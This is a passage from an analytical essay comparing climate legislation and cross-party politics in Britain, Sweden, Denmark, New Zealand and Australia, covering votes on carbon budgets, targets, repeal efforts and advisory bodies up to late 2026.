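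The most likely reason for the change is competition from Reform UK, the right-wing party led by Nigel Farage. The Liberal Democrat climate spokeswoman, Pippa Heylings, accused the Conservatives of "following Farage". She is an opponent, but the voting lists of June 2026 provide better evidence. Of the six Reform MPs who opposed the seventh carbon budget, at least four had previously sat as Conservatives, including the former cabinet ministers Robert Jenrick and Suella Braverman. Rivalry between parties had raised the targets when a Conservative leader was trying, in 2006, to win over voters who thought his party nasty and old-fashioned. It worked just as strongly in the other direction by 2025, when the Conservatives were losing politicians to a party that wanted to abandon net zero.

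The Act's timetable then forced everyone to take a position, because Parliament had to set the seventh budget by the end of June 2026. Ed Miliband (2026), who was energy secretary again, proposed a cap of 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042, about 87 per cent below the 1990 level. Beament reported in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK’s climate emissions by 2040* that this followed the committee's advice.

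Two further measures settled questions left open in 2008. One formally included Britain's share of international aviation and shipping emissions in the carbon budgets from the sixth onwards, eighteen years after Labour backbenchers had threatened to rebel over the issue. The other ensured that Britain would meet the fifth budget through emissions cuts at home, without buying cuts abroad. Katie White, the climate minister, covered all three measures in her opening speech, which Westminster Brief's *Climate Change* reproduces.

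The seventh budget is much steeper than anything Britain has managed so far. Heylings, in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*, puts the fall in emissions since the Act passed at almost 42 per cent. Over about 17 years that is roughly 3 per cent a year, close to the pace that the original 80 per cent target needed. (Slow economic growth helped.) If emissions started near the first budget's cap of 604 million tonnes a year, a 42 per cent fall leaves about 350 million. The seventh budget allows an average of 107 million, centred on 2040. If *r* is the annual rate of decline over the 15 years from 2025,

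350(1 − *r*)¹⁵ = 107,

which gives an *r* of about 7.6 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, since the new cap includes aviation and shipping and the starting figure does not. The parties had agreed on the Act while Britain was cutting emissions at 3 per cent a year, mostly in places where voters did not notice. They were now voting on a pace more than twice as fast, and the committee expected it to require heat pumps instead of new boilers, electric cars, and less meat and dairy.

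The Lords voted first, on 23 June. They voted 61 to 60 for an amendment regretting that the budget would, among other things, raise energy prices and speed up the loss of industry. It did not stop the budget. UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) lists 57 Conservatives in favour of the amendment, among them Lord Lilley, who as Peter Lilley had asked in the Commons in 2008 for a cost-benefit analysis. The only Conservative to vote against it was Lord Deben, who as John Gummer had seconded the 2005 motion calling for a climate bill, and who later chaired the committee for more than a decade.

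The Commons voted the next day, which White told MPs was the hottest June day on record. The motion passed by 332 to 94, according to Ayes and Noes' *How do MPs vote on Environment / Climate?*. A breakdown by name, TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), comes to 329 and 93, a small discrepancy that makes no difference to the pattern:

| Party | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 264 | 0 |
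| Liberal Democrat | 50 | 0 |
| Conservative | 0 | 85 |
| Reform UK | 0 | 6 |
| Others | 15 | 2 |

Only three MPs opposed the whole Act in 2008. In 2026 no Conservative voted for a budget under it, although 30 were absent, including Badenoch and the former prime minister Rishi Sunak. MPs outside the Labour Party voted against the budget by 93 to 65.

Individual Conservatives had also begun to introduce repeal bills. Sir Christopher Chope presented the *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) early in the 2026–27 session, though such bills almost never become law without the government's help. In September another Conservative, Andrew Bowie, planned to ask the Commons to abolish both the Act and the committee, but withdrew the night before. Heylings suggests that his party may have had second thoughts, or that the procedure may have been unavailable to him because it is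 meant for backbenchers and he had just become shadow energy secretary, but she admits that she does not know. The second explanation seems more plausible, since a party backing away from repeal would be unlikely to give the energy brief to the man proposing it.

Reform had promised to abandon net zero policies and support more oil and gas drilling, so both parties on the right now opposed the framework the Conservatives had helped create.

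### The argument over energy bills

The critics' case rests mainly on electricity prices. The *Climate Change Act special Brief* (2025), which sets out the party's argument for repeal, claims that Britain has the highest electricity prices in the world, and that this makes it "a warning, not an example" to other countries. This is a serious point because British emissions are a small part of the world's. The Act can do much for the climate only if other countries copy it, and they will not want to copy a country that seems to have made itself poorer.

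The Conservatives also blame the Act for court cases that delayed a high-speed railway, a third runway at Heathrow and the government's road programme. In August 2026 Claire Coutinho, then shadow energy secretary, made the broader complaint that politicians had handed power to "unaccountable bodies who pay no price for being wrong". The committee has never had the power to decide anything, but she could reply that advising differs little from deciding when every government accepts the committee's figure.

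To quantify its case, the party commissioned an analysis from Onward, a Conservative-leaning think tank, and the advisory firm Transira Energy. Onward suggested that families would save £540 a year if Britain slowed the shift to renewable power and relied more on gas and nuclear energy. But the analysis compares ways of running the electricity grid, and the Act does not prescribe one. Labour chose its own goal of a 95 per cent carbon-free grid by 2030. A government could follow much of Onward's plan without repealing anything, provided it found equal emissions cuts elsewhere. The calculation above suggests that this would be hard, so the critics are probably right that their energy policy is incompatible with the seventh budget.

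Labour ministers reply that gas is the real danger. They point to two surges in fossil fuel prices in about five years, the first after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the second during the conflict in the Middle East. Simon Francis, who coordinates the End Fuel Poverty Coalition, argued that Britain could not lower bills by relying longer on gas bought at world prices. Onward's answer includes more nuclear power, which avoids some of that risk, but the plants take many years to build.

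Defenders also point to jobs. An open *Letter to Kemi Badenoch* (2025), published by the Green MP Carla Denyer, put the value of the clean economy at more than £83 billion and its workforce at nearly a million. The CBI had once been the leading opponent of Brown's energy tax, but by June 2026 its economics consultancy was putting the figures at £105 billion and 1.1 million workers. The job counts matter politically because they show how many people have an interest in climate policy, but they don't measure how many jobs the policy has added, since many of these people would otherwise have found other work.

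Smeeton's *Analysis*, a response to the June debate for a think tank that supports net zero, shows that employment in the production industries fell from 8.6 million in 1970 to 3.9 million in 2002. Britain's industrial decline therefore began well before the Act. A more reasonable complaint is that high energy prices have made the decline worse since 2008, and these figures do not rule that out. Some evidence counts against the related charge that Britain has merely moved its emissions abroad. Lockwood cites research finding that most of the fall in industrial emissions came from greater energy efficiency, and only some from factories closing or relocating.

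The committee expects families to save hundreds of pounds a year by the middle of the century, but that is decades away for a household choosing a boiler in 2026. This delay is the electoral problem with long-horizon laws. The Commons Environmental Audit Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, warned that ministers could not assume public consent where costs come early and fall unevenly while benefits come later, according to Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*. It wanted the government to pay for some policies through general taxation instead of electricity bills.

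Ministers were already moving that way. In December 2026 they brought forward a bill to make permanent the transfer of 75 per cent of what households paid for an older renewable energy subsidy from energy bills to public spending, as the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero announced in *Energy Secretary to protect Britain from “broken” energy system*. They had also removed value added tax from household electricity bills. Cameron had moved other green costs off bills in 2013 for much the same reason. The transfer makes electricity look cheaper and spreads the burden more fairly, because people with higher incomes pay more tax. But the cost remains, and ministers must now weigh it against spending on hospitals and schools in every budget.

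### What repeal would take

Parliament passed the Act by a simple majority and could repeal it the same way. No court could prevent a repeal, and the committee could only advise against it.

The procedures Parliament set up in 2008 have proved durable, though repeal would end them. In June 2026 ministers proposed a budget on time, at the level the committee had advised, and MPs approved it, even though the main opposition party had disowned the law months before. Without the Act's timetable, a government worried about energy bills could easily have put off the decision until after the next election. But the timetable also gave the Act's opponents a set date to vote against it in a recorded vote.

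The committee's information was similarly durable, but its usefulness depended on the parties wanting the same thing, which the law could not ensure. Shared facts help such parties settle how fast to act, but they help much less when parties disagree about whether to act at all, particularly once one of them has decided that the experts are part of the problem.

The next general election is due by the summer of 2029, and the seventh carbon budget does not begin until 2038. A firm considering building for that market faces at least two elections before then, and both parties on the right promise to scrap the targets it would rely on. On the invented figures used earlier, the firm should invest only if the law has at least about an 82 per cent chance of surviving each election.

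## Sweden and Denmark: climate laws negotiated between parties

No disaster prompted the climate laws in Sweden and Denmark. Politicians in both countries tried to commit the parties themselves to the law, whereas in Britain Conservative leaders could take their party into the climate consensus and out again. In Sweden, politicians from seven parties wrote the proposal together before the government drafted a bill. In Denmark, eight parties signed an agreement that gives each of them a say over later changes.

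### Sweden's all-party committee

Swedish governments routinely appoint committees of inquiry before they legislate. In July 2010 the government created one, the Committee on Environmental Objectives (Miljömålsberedningen), for environmental problems that civil servants cannot settle because settling them requires long-term political trade-offs. The best account of its work on climate is Karlsson's *Sweden's Climate Act* (2021), which draws on interviews with eight people close to the negotiations, most of them members of both the committee and parliament.

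In December 2014 a new government of Social Democrats and Greens shut down its predecessor's inquiry into reaching zero emissions and gave its task to the committee. It also asked the committee to consider a climate act. The Greens had wanted one for years, citing the British act. The opposition complained about the lost inquiry, but its four parties (the Moderates, Liberals, Centre Party and Christian Democrats) joined the Social Democrats, Greens and Left Party on the committee. The far-right Sweden Democrats had no seat, allegedly because they had not yet entered parliament when the government created the committee.

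Only the politicians could vote. About 30 experts from ministries, business, trade unions and environmental groups advised them, according to Hannerz's slides, *Swedish climate policy framework* (2019). The politicians also met without the experts, so that they could ask "silly questions" without the newspapers reporting it. They visited Britain, where politicians told them that fears about cost and competitiveness had mostly proved unfounded. They also attended the 2015 Paris climate summit. Most interviewees thought that Sweden would have passed a climate act without the summit, but that the summit moved the net-zero target from 2050 to 2045.

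Employers and unions had wanted a date near the end of the century. Several members thought these groups' cost estimates were vague and extreme, and largely ignored them. Some members were worried about costs at first, but concluded from expert reports that nobody could forecast the economic effects over several decades well enough to settle the argument. Others avoided the subject because they expected a broad agreement to be useful, for instance in getting the proposal past the Finance Ministry.

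Karlsson attended most of the meetings as an appointed expert, so the people he interviewed may have described the process more favorably to him than they would have to a stranger. But they had little reason to claim falsely that they had avoided the question of cost, and avoiding it caused trouble later.

### The framework of 2017

The committee proposed its framework unanimously in March 2016. The seven parties together held almost 90 per cent of the votes in the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, according to the Government Offices of Sweden's *A climate policy framework and a climate and clean air strategy* (2016). The Riksdag passed the Climate Act in 2017 by 254 votes to 41, with only the Sweden Democrats opposed, The Independent reported.

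The framework has three parts:

- The targets require net zero emissions by 2045 at the latest, with emissions inside Sweden at least 85 per cent below their 1990 level. Sectors outside the EU's emissions trading scheme should cut theirs by 63 per cent by 2030, and domestic transport, apart from aviation, by 70 per cent between 2010 and 2030.
- The Climate Act obliges the government to report on progress every year and to publish an action plan in the year after each election.
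- The Climate Policy Council, an independent expert body, judges whether the government's policies as a whole fit the targets. Its remit covers every policy area, as the Climate Policy Council's *The Climate Policy Framework* explains, so it can criticise a road-building plan or a tax cut.

The Act requires ministers to work towards whatever climate target the Riksdag has set. The 2045 target is not in the Act itself, so the Riksdag can change it without amending the law. Committee members felt that a statute should not bind the government on a question of values. The Council on Legislation, which reviews Swedish bills, criticised the result as brief and vague.

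Karlsson doubts that putting the target in the Act would have achieved much, because Swedish governments of both blocs had kept or tightened the country's environmental objectives for two decades. But he also notes that Sweden was on course to meet only one of its 16 objectives on time. This suggests that Swedish parties readily keep targets even when the country is going to miss them.

### New governments, old targets

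In 2022 the Moderates, Christian Democrats and Liberals formed a government that depended on the Sweden Democrats' support. They had promised voters cheaper fuel. The new climate minister, Romina Pourmokhtari, insisted that the government had not lowered its ambition for 2030 and would rely on long-term measures such as electrification, according to SVT's *Romina Pourmokhtari (L): Utsläppsmålen står fast*.

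The Swedish government cut fuel taxes and reduced the amount of biofuel that suppliers had to blend into petrol and diesel. In 2023 the Climate Policy Council concluded that national policy changes would increase emissions for the first time in at least two decades, as Svenska Yle's *Stor förändring i klimatpolitiken sedan svensk högersväng* reported. The council had no power beyond publishing its finding.

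That November the Sweden Democrats accepted the 2045 target, so all eight parties in the Riksdag now supported it (The Local, *Sweden Democrats make U-turn and agree to support government climate targets*, 2023). They probably gave up little by doing so. *The government's climate action plan* (Government of Sweden), which set out the policies for meeting the targets, rested on a deal between them and the three governing parties, so four of the eight parties decided how to meet the target.

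Sweden's emissions rose by 7 per cent in 2024. They fell by 3 per cent in 2025, mainly because the government had brought back a blending requirement, according to environment agency figures in Head Topics' *Sveriges klimatutsläpp minskade med tre procent 2025*. Omni's *Pourmokhtari positiv trots ökat avstånd till målen* reported that the fall undid less than half of the rise and left emissions 950,000 tonnes higher than when the government took office.

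Meanwhile the government had asked the all-party committee, which now had a member from each of the eight parties, to bring the 2030 target closer to EU rules. The committee's report, Miljömålsberedningen's *Sveriges nationella klimatmål* (2025), proposed a nearly unchanged limit of about 17.3 million tonnes for sectors outside emissions trading. The old formula gave 17.1 million, which EU accounting changes would probably have raised to 17.6 million. The proposal would let the government exceed the limit by up to 4.3 million tonnes, compared with 3.7 million under the old formula, if it made up the difference with offsets such as emission cuts abroad.

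The Christian Democrats had wanted to drop Sweden's separate interim targets and rely on the EU's. Kjell-Arne Ottosson, their member on the committee, wrote that he could find no broad majority for this, but he signed anyway. The committee had made it harder for a governing party to weaken a target it disliked.

The protection did not last long. Pourmokhtari welcomed the agreement on 30 October 2025 and dismissed talk that targets had been abolished as nonsense. Early in 2026 she said that Sweden could not meet the transport target without banning driving on certain days, and proposed an electrification target instead. Interia's *Lider elektromobilności zmienia zdanie. Inaczej zakaz jazdy autem* reported a 19 per cent cut in transport emissions since 2010, against the 70 per cent required by 2030. The Sweden Democrats called her decision strange, even though they wanted the transport target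 abolished.

Ulf Kristersson remained prime minister after the 2026 election, leading a minority government that now includes the Centre Party. The government holds 136 of the 349 seats and will depend on other parties, mainly the Sweden Democrats, to pass some laws, according to Dnews' *Σουηδία*. In 2025, Rickard Nordin, the Centre's member on the committee, wrote that Kristersson's government had given up on climate policy and that Sweden needed a new one. The Centre now holds five of the 24 ministerial posts.

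The framework is still in force. In November the government published the yearly report that the Act requires, which showed a widening gap to both the Swedish and the EU targets (Sandin 2026, *Regeringens facit*). But when Kristersson presented his programme in December, he promised to meet Sweden's EU commitments and did not mention the national targets (Sandin 2026, *Det här vill regeringen med miljöpolitiken*).

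This may be because nobody outside Sweden can penalise it for missing its own targets, whereas a country that misses its EU commitment has to buy surplus emission allowances from other members or eventually pay fines. The European Commission had just asked Sweden for a plan to close its shortfall, and Johansson (2026) warned in *EU ger Sverige bakläxa om utsläppen* that doing nothing could be expensive.

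### Denmark's written agreement

Danish governments seldom have a majority. To pass a major reform, they usually negotiate with other parties and record the result in a *forlig*, or political settlement. By convention, the signatories vote for the laws that carry it out, and nobody changes those laws unless every signatory agrees. A party can leave, normally by giving notice before an election so that voters can judge its decision.

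No court enforces a forlig, and it binds only the parties that signed it. But it can be harder to change than an ordinary statute. Parliament can amend a statute by a simple majority, while a single signatory can hold up a change to a forlig even if most of parliament wants it.

Denmark's 2014 climate act contained little beyond a target for 2050, an advisory council and a reporting duty, as the Danish Council on Climate Change observed in *A framework for Danish climate policy* (2019). In January 2019 campaigners launched a citizens' proposal for a stronger law, and more than 50,000 people, around 1 per cent of the population, signed it within a week. Parliament did not adopt the proposal, but by the general election in June climate change had become a leading issue and the parties were competing to promise more action on it, according to *The law that could make climate change* (2020).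 Much the same competitive consensus had produced the British Act.

After the Danish election, Mette Frederiksen's Social Democrats needed the support of three other parties on the left to take office, and the four agreed in writing that the government would propose a climate bill with binding targets. Her ministers then negotiated with the rest of parliament. On 6 December 2019, eight of the ten parties agreed to the new law (Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities' *During the COP, Denmark passes Climate Act* (2019)). The climate minister, Dan Jørgensen, said that the agreement would also bind future governments to the 2030 target.

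World-Energy reported that more than 90 per cent of members voted for the Act. Parties can leave a forlig and parliament can repeal an act, so the article went too far in calling the law virtually impossible to overturn before 2050. It argued more convincingly that if the measures prove unpopular, politicians will struggle to blame each other because nearly all of them agreed to the law.

### The Danish Act and its targets

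The 2020 Act requires Denmark to cut emissions by 70 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030 and to reach climate neutrality by 2050. Unlike the Swedish Act, it contains the targets themselves. Every five years the government must set a new target for ten years ahead.

Each year the minister publishes a climate programme and assesses whether the country will probably meet its targets. Parliament examines the government's efforts, and if they fall short, the minister has a duty to act, immediately according to CleanTechnica's *The Rule Of Climate Law* (2019). The Act also doubled the Danish Council on Climate Change's funding and let it elect its own chair and members, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Climate Act*. In Sweden, the committee had proposed similar independence for the climate council, but the government kept the power to appoint members, acting on the council's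 suggestions.

The duty to act depends on someone concluding that the country is off course, and a dispute in 2026 showed why this is a weakness. Frederiksen's new government planned to raise the 2035 target from 82 per cent to at least 85 per cent. Existing policies would achieve about 80 per cent, leaving a gap of 4.3 million tonnes. In September the climate minister, Samira Nawa, nevertheless declared that the government had shown how it would meet the 2035 target. B.T.'s *Klimaminister kritiseres for at blåstemple indfrielse af 2035-mål for tidligt* (2026) reported the criticism that followed.

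The minister used a term that normally means the council has seen enough well-documented measures to think success likely. The council replied in November that the government needed a strategy and new policies, but said it would not rule on her claim until February 2027, according to B.T.'s *Klimarådet efterlyser strategi fra regeringen for at opnå 2035-målet* (2026). A minister who can certify her own plan can easily avoid the duty to act, at least for a few months. The council can contradict her in public, and is more likely to do so because it controls its own membership.

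Denmark should still meet its 2030 target, but narrowly. Xinhua's *Denmark unveils annual climate plan as margin for 2030 target narrows* (2026) reported that the expected margin had shrunk from 1.5 million tonnes to 0.4 million in a year. If 5 percentage points amount to 4.3 million tonnes, the remaining margin is less than half a percentage point.

### Shared authorship or a veto

The Swedish method relies on politicians defending a text they helped to write. Committee members used its evidence to win over their own parties, and together they kept the 2030 target in 2025. But no party had promised to consult the others before changing policy, so a minister could disown part of the agreement in a television interview, and a government could cut the blending duty with the votes of one bloc.

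A Danish signatory has a formal veto, which exists because the parties agreed to respect it. The vetoes behind the American pension settlements came from the constitution and from allies in Congress. One person told Karlsson that consensus is often undesirable if it stops more ambitious policies later. That danger is greater where each party has a veto.

The emissions figures do not by themselves show that the Danish veto works better. Frederiksen has been prime minister since 2019, first in a minority government, then in coalition with the Liberals and Moderates, and since June 2026 in a four-party government of the centre-left. No government led by her opponents has yet had to decide whether to keep the Act, a test that Sweden's law has already faced.

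### Could other countries copy them?

Both countries use proportional representation, which gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes and usually leaves none with a majority. Twelve parties sit in the Danish parliament, and the present government holds 82 of its 179 seats, according to Swissinfo's *Gobierno de centroizquierda danés apostará por rebajas fiscales, ecología y más bienestar*. Danish parties have good reason to keep their agreements, because a party that breaks one may need the same rivals' votes a few months later.

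Sweden shows that proportional representation is not enough to make parties cooperate. Its parties had sorted themselves into two hostile blocs, and members of the committee valued the committee partly as a way around that division. Minority government gives small parties leverage to strengthen climate policy or to weaken it. Denmark's left-wing parties secured a commitment to a climate law in return for supporting Frederiksen. The Sweden Democrats used similar leverage to demand an end to the blending duty, and threatened a government crisis if the duty stayed.

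The committee would be the easier of the two to copy. It needs politicians with enough standing to persuade their parties, a professional staff, private meetings, about a year to work, and a government willing to introduce the resulting bill. None of this requires a particular electoral system. Sweden uses a similar body for defence, and in June 2026 four parties asked for another to plan roads and railways, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Utskott ställer sig bakom regeringens plan för transportinfrastrukturen 2026–2037* (2026).

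A forlig would work less well in countries where a party can expect to win a majority and govern alone, because the only penalty for breaking it is the distrust of other parties, whose support such a party doesn't need. British parties could sign one, but the next government with a large majority could ignore it with few consequences.

### Leaving the hard choices for later

Critics of broad bargains argue that parties reach them by agreeing on a distant target and postponing the decision about who pays. The Swedish negotiations support this. Seven parties backed the targets in March 2016. When the committee published its strategy for meeting them three months later, only six parties signed, even though it contained few concrete measures (Government Offices of Sweden's *Broad consensus in Riksdag on proposal for Sweden's future* (2016)). The price of fuel, which the agreement had not settled,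 helped to decide Swedish climate policy after 2022.

Emissions are a fair test of the criticism but an imperfect way to compare the two countries. Sweden began replacing fossil fuels in home heating in the 1970s and taxed carbon dioxide from around 1990, so by 2017 it had already made many of the easier cuts. Much of what remained came from cars and lorries, where drivers notice the cost. Sweden's blending duty did work, as emissions rose after the government weakened it and fell after the government brought a requirement back. The bargain failed because it protected the emissions target but not the blending duty.

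The Danes postponed hard choices as well. In 2019 they could not agree on a target for 2025, so they promised to hear the council's advice and let a majority decide. In 2021 parliament set the target at 50 to 54 per cent, according to Climate Policy Radar's *The Climate Act*. Farming has proved harder, and the government expects to cut emissions from agriculture, forestry and land use by about 52 per cent by 2030, short of the binding target of 55 to 65 per cent. It plans to review the shortfall in 2027, which leaves three years to make farmers change or to find the cuts elsewhere.

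## New Zealand and Australia: climate laws weakened and repealed

New Zealand's parliament passed its Zero Carbon Act in November 2019 with no party voting against it. Australia's parliament had put a price on carbon emissions in 2011, although the conservative opposition voted against it. The centre-right later came to power in both countries, and it weakened the Act in New Zealand and abolished the carbon price in Australia. Neither country had anything like Sweden's all-party committee or Denmark's written settlement, so New Zealand's opposition had made no commitment beyond its vote.

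### How New Zealand's opposition came to vote yes

In 2017, Generation Zero, a youth climate organisation, published a blueprint for a Zero Carbon Act modelled on the British law. Labour and the Greens took up the idea and won power that October with the nationalist New Zealand First party. In September 2019, while MPs were still considering the bill, school strikers led marches that drew about 170,000 people, by the organisers' estimate, in a country of just under five million.

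The three governing parties had enough votes to pass the Zero Carbon Bill alone (Newshub, *'Historic moment': MPs erupt in applause as Zero Carbon Bill passes*, 2019). But the climate minister, James Shaw of the Greens, spent close to a year negotiating with the centre-right opposition, the National Party, because he wanted a law that would last through changes of government.

Shaw did not know how National would vote until the final debate. The night before, parliament had rejected National's proposed amendments. On the morning of the vote, Judith Collins, a senior National MP, tweeted that she did not support the bill in its current form and called Labour and the Greens "anti-farmer", according to Farmers Weekly. An hour before National announced its position, the deputy prime minister was still asking Shaw what the party would do. National's leader, Simon Bridges, then announced that the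 party would vote for the bill and promised to make its changes if it won the next election, as 1News' *Ardern hails 'historic moment' for NZ as Zero Carbon Bill passes* (2019) reported.

In 2019, 119 of New Zealand's 120 MPs voted to pass the Zero Carbon bill (The Spinoff, *119 of 120 MPs just voted to pass NZ’s historic Zero Carbon*, 2019). Down To Earth's *Centre-right opposition National Party backs Jacinda Ardern govt* reports one vote against, but RNZ's *zero carbon bill passes final reading* (2019) reports that David Seymour, the only MP from the right-wing ACT party, was absent.

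Shaw's patience won him National's votes, but the two sides made no bargain. National got none of its amendments and could take back anything it conceded. Like the British Conservatives in 2008, it could not block the bill, but unlike them, it said openly on the day of the vote which law it would prefer.

### A softer target for methane

The Act requires emissions of every greenhouse gas except biogenic methane, which comes mostly from livestock, to reach net zero by 2050. Biogenic methane emissions must fall to 10 per cent below their 2017 level by 2030 and to 24 to 47 per cent below it by 2050.

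Farming explains the exception. New Zealand has more than 10 million cows and some 28 million sheep, and almost half its emissions come from agriculture, according to TRT World's *New Zealand passes law aimed at combating climate change*. There is also a scientific reason to treat methane separately. Much of the carbon dioxide from a car stays in the air for centuries, so each year's emissions add to the warming. Methane breaks down after roughly twelve years on average. If a country's herds emit *E* tonnes a year and the gas lasts *L* years on average, the amount in the air eventually settles at

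*E* × *L*,

and stays there as long as the herds stay the same. A steady herd therefore keeps up the warming it has already caused but adds fairly little to it. On the other hand, methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide while it lasts, so cutting it brings quick results.

The lower target gave farmers less to fight, but the NZ Herald reported that their allies in National still opposed the range of 24 to 47 per cent, which went into the bill at New Zealand First's insistence. National, Labour and the Greens would all have preferred to involve the new Climate Change Commission in the decision. The range also left much of the argument for later, because the top figure would require farmers to cut nearly twice as much as the bottom one.

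Like the British committee, the Commission is an independent public body, and ministers take all the decisions. Under the 2019 Act it advises on the 2050 target, on five-year emissions budgets like Britain's and on the direction of the government's plan for meeting each budget. It also reports publicly on progress every year. The Ministry for the Environment's *Climate Change Response (Zero Carbon) Amendment Act 2019* describes the Commission's purpose as helping to keep "successive governments on track".

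### What National changed in office

National lost the 2020 election and returned to power in 2023 under Christopher Luxon, in coalition with ACT and New Zealand First. The new government dealt with farming first. New Zealand's emissions trading scheme requires companies to hand over a permit, or unit, for each tonne they emit. Under existing law, meat, dairy and fertiliser processors would have started paying for farm emissions in 2025, and farmers in 2027, according to RNZ (2024). In 2024 parliament took farming out of the scheme.

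The government next weakened the methane target. The Commission had advised ministers to strengthen the 2050 target so that New Zealand would eventually remove more carbon dioxide than it emitted, arguing that damage from climate change was arriving sooner and more severely than people had expected in 2019 (RNZ, 2025). Ministers rejected this advice. In October 2025 they announced that they would keep net zero for the other gases but lower the target for cutting methane, from a range that started at 24 per cent to one of 14 to 24 per cent.

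They took the new figure from a separate panel of scientists, which the government had set up in 2024 to answer the narrower question of how far methane emissions would have to fall for New Zealand's herds to cause no more warming than they had in 2017. A modest cut is needed because the oceans respond slowly, so temperatures keep rising slowly for a while even when the amount of methane in the air is constant.

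The science was respectable, but it could not show that "no additional warming" is the right standard. A country that adopts it keeps the warming its herds already cause, although deeper cuts would reduce it. Farmers can fairly answer that nobody requires power stations to remove the carbon dioxide they emitted decades ago. The dispute is about who should bear the burden, and ministers settled most of it when they chose the panel's question, before the scientists began their work.

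Parliament passed the change in December 2025, within a week of its introduction. The government used urgency, a procedure that let it skip the select committee stage and the public submissions that come with it. RNZ's *The House* called the bill one of the two most controversial of the week. Opposition MPs criticised the method behind the new target during a day of debate that lasted nearly 15 hours.

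New Zealand Parliament's *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025* (2025) also adds food production to the matters that ministers and the Commission must weigh when setting budgets, and orders another review of the methane target by the end of 2040. A less conspicuous clause, which probably matters more in the short run, changes how ministers decide the number of units to sell in the emissions trading scheme. Selling fewer units raises the carbon price. Ministers previously had to be satisfied that their decision accorded with New Zealand's pledge under the Paris climate agreement, or justify the difference, but the Act removes this requirement.

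Lawyers for Climate Action's *Changes announced to the Climate Change Response Act 2002* argues that ministers did this because they had no credible plan to meet the pledge. The country was on course to miss its 2030 commitment by 84 million tonnes, about a year of its emissions. The group campaigns on climate and has taken the government to court over its emissions plan, so its reading of ministers' motives is not neutral. But Luxon's statements partly support it. The Treasury estimated that meeting the pledge could take up to $5 billion in foreign carbon credits, and he refused to spend billions on them.

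### The Commission's role and the 2026 election

In September 2025 the climate minister, Simon Watts, repeatedly denied any plan to stop the Commission advising on emissions reduction plans. Two days later his office confirmed that the government was considering it, according to 1News' *Govt considers sidelining Climate Change Commission from emissions advice* (2025). In July 2026 the government introduced a bill to end this advice.

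The Ministry for the Environment's *About the amendment Bill* presents the change as removing duplication. The Commission would still advise on budgets and targets and report on progress every year, and a minister could still ask for its views on a plan. But the government could write a plan without first receiving the Commission's policy advice. The Commission had found serious shortcomings in the government's second plan, and one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought ministers wanted to cut its role because they disliked its advice. The timing makes this plausible. Some of the bill's changes are routine, though, and Lawyers for Climate Action conceded that parts of it might have won support from both sides.

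The bill had not had its first reading as of July, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Climate Change Response Amendment Bill* (2026), and *The Big Picture* (Garvan, Massey and colleagues, 2026) still described it as a proposal on 3 September. Parliament sat for the last time before the election on 23 September, with more than 60 bills unfinished (News Wire, *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished*, 2026). This bill was very probably among them. Unfinished bills lapse when parliament dissolves, but the next parliament can revive them.

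Parliament did pass a different climate law in August, voting 67 to 53 to block lawsuits that seek to hold companies liable for climate damage. The law ended a Māori activist's case against six large firms. CNA's *New Zealand blocks lawsuits against firms over climate harm* reported that the justice minister, Paul Goldsmith, argued that such cases contradicted "the framework Parliament has already enacted". His government was using the Zero Carbon framework to protect companies from the courts while it weakened the framework's constraints on ministers. Labour promised to repeal the new law.

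The election on 7 November left Luxon's coalition with 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority. The centrist Opportunity Party's seven MPs could give him that majority. One of the party's five conditions for supporting any government is that New Zealand recommit to the Paris Agreement and protect the Commission's role, according to Outlook India's *One Seat Short Of Power*. Luxon had already called staying in the agreement a bottom line, but ACT wanted to leave unless New Zealand could set easier targets, and New Zealand First also had doubts, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Staying in Paris climate deal non-negotiable in coalition negotiations, Luxon says*. Luxon met Opportunity's leader on 29 November. Analysts told Reuters that the talks could run into 2027, according to The Straits Times' *New Zealand PM Luxon holds ‘constructive’ coalition talks with Opportunity’s Wong*.

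### Australia loses its deal by one vote

Australia once came close to a cross-party carbon price. At the 2007 election, both the conservative prime minister, John Howard, and his Labor challenger, Kevin Rudd, promised an emissions trading scheme. Rudd won but did not control the Senate, the upper house, so he needed votes from other parties. In November 2009 his ministers reached a deal with Malcolm Turnbull, who led the Liberals, the larger party in the conservative Coalition. In return for Turnbull's support, the government agreed to give coal mines and power generators more compensation and to exclude farming from the scheme.

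Many of his own MPs rebelled. On 1 December Tony Abbott, who opposed the deal, took the Liberal leadership from him by 42 votes to 41, with one spoiled ballot. The next day the Senate rejected the scheme by 41 votes to 33.

Straight after choosing Abbott as leader by one vote, Liberal MPs voted by nearly two to one against passing the scheme. Even if Turnbull had survived, he would have been leading a party that mostly rejected his policy. The scheme came closer to passing in the Senate, where two Liberal senators defied Abbott and supported the bill, but the five Greens opposed it as too weak. If the Greens had switched, it would have passed by 38 to 36.

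Rudd shelved the scheme in April 2010, and Julia Gillard replaced him as prime minister two months later. Before that year's election, she told voters there would be "no carbon tax under the government I lead". She did not win a majority, and the Greens and independents whose support she needed wanted a carbon price. The House of Representatives passed one in October 2011 by 74 to 72, and the Senate passed it in November by 36 to 32, with no Coalition member voting for it.

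### The carbon price and its repeal

From July 2012 a few hundred large emitters paid A$23 for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, and the price rose slightly each year. In 2015 the fixed price was due to be replaced by a trading scheme with a floating price, much like the one Turnbull had negotiated. Until then it worked like a tax, and Abbott repeatedly called it one. He made a "pledge in blood" to repeal it. Since he was likely to be the next prime minister, companies had little reason to invest on the assumption that the law would last.

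The same package created three bodies, each with its own statute. The Climate Change Authority advised on emissions caps and reviewed the scheme. The Clean Energy Finance Corporation had A$10 billion to lend or invest, and the Australian Renewable Energy Agency gave grants.

Abbott won the 2013 election easily, but Labor and the Greens could block him in the Senate until new senators took their seats in July 2014. After that he depended on a small party led by the mining magnate Clive Palmer. Palmer supported ending the carbon price, but in June 2014, standing beside Al Gore, he announced that his senators would not vote to abolish the Authority or the Finance Corporation. The Senate repealed the carbon price on 17 July by 39 to 32, and the Authority, the Finance Corporation and the grants agency all survived.

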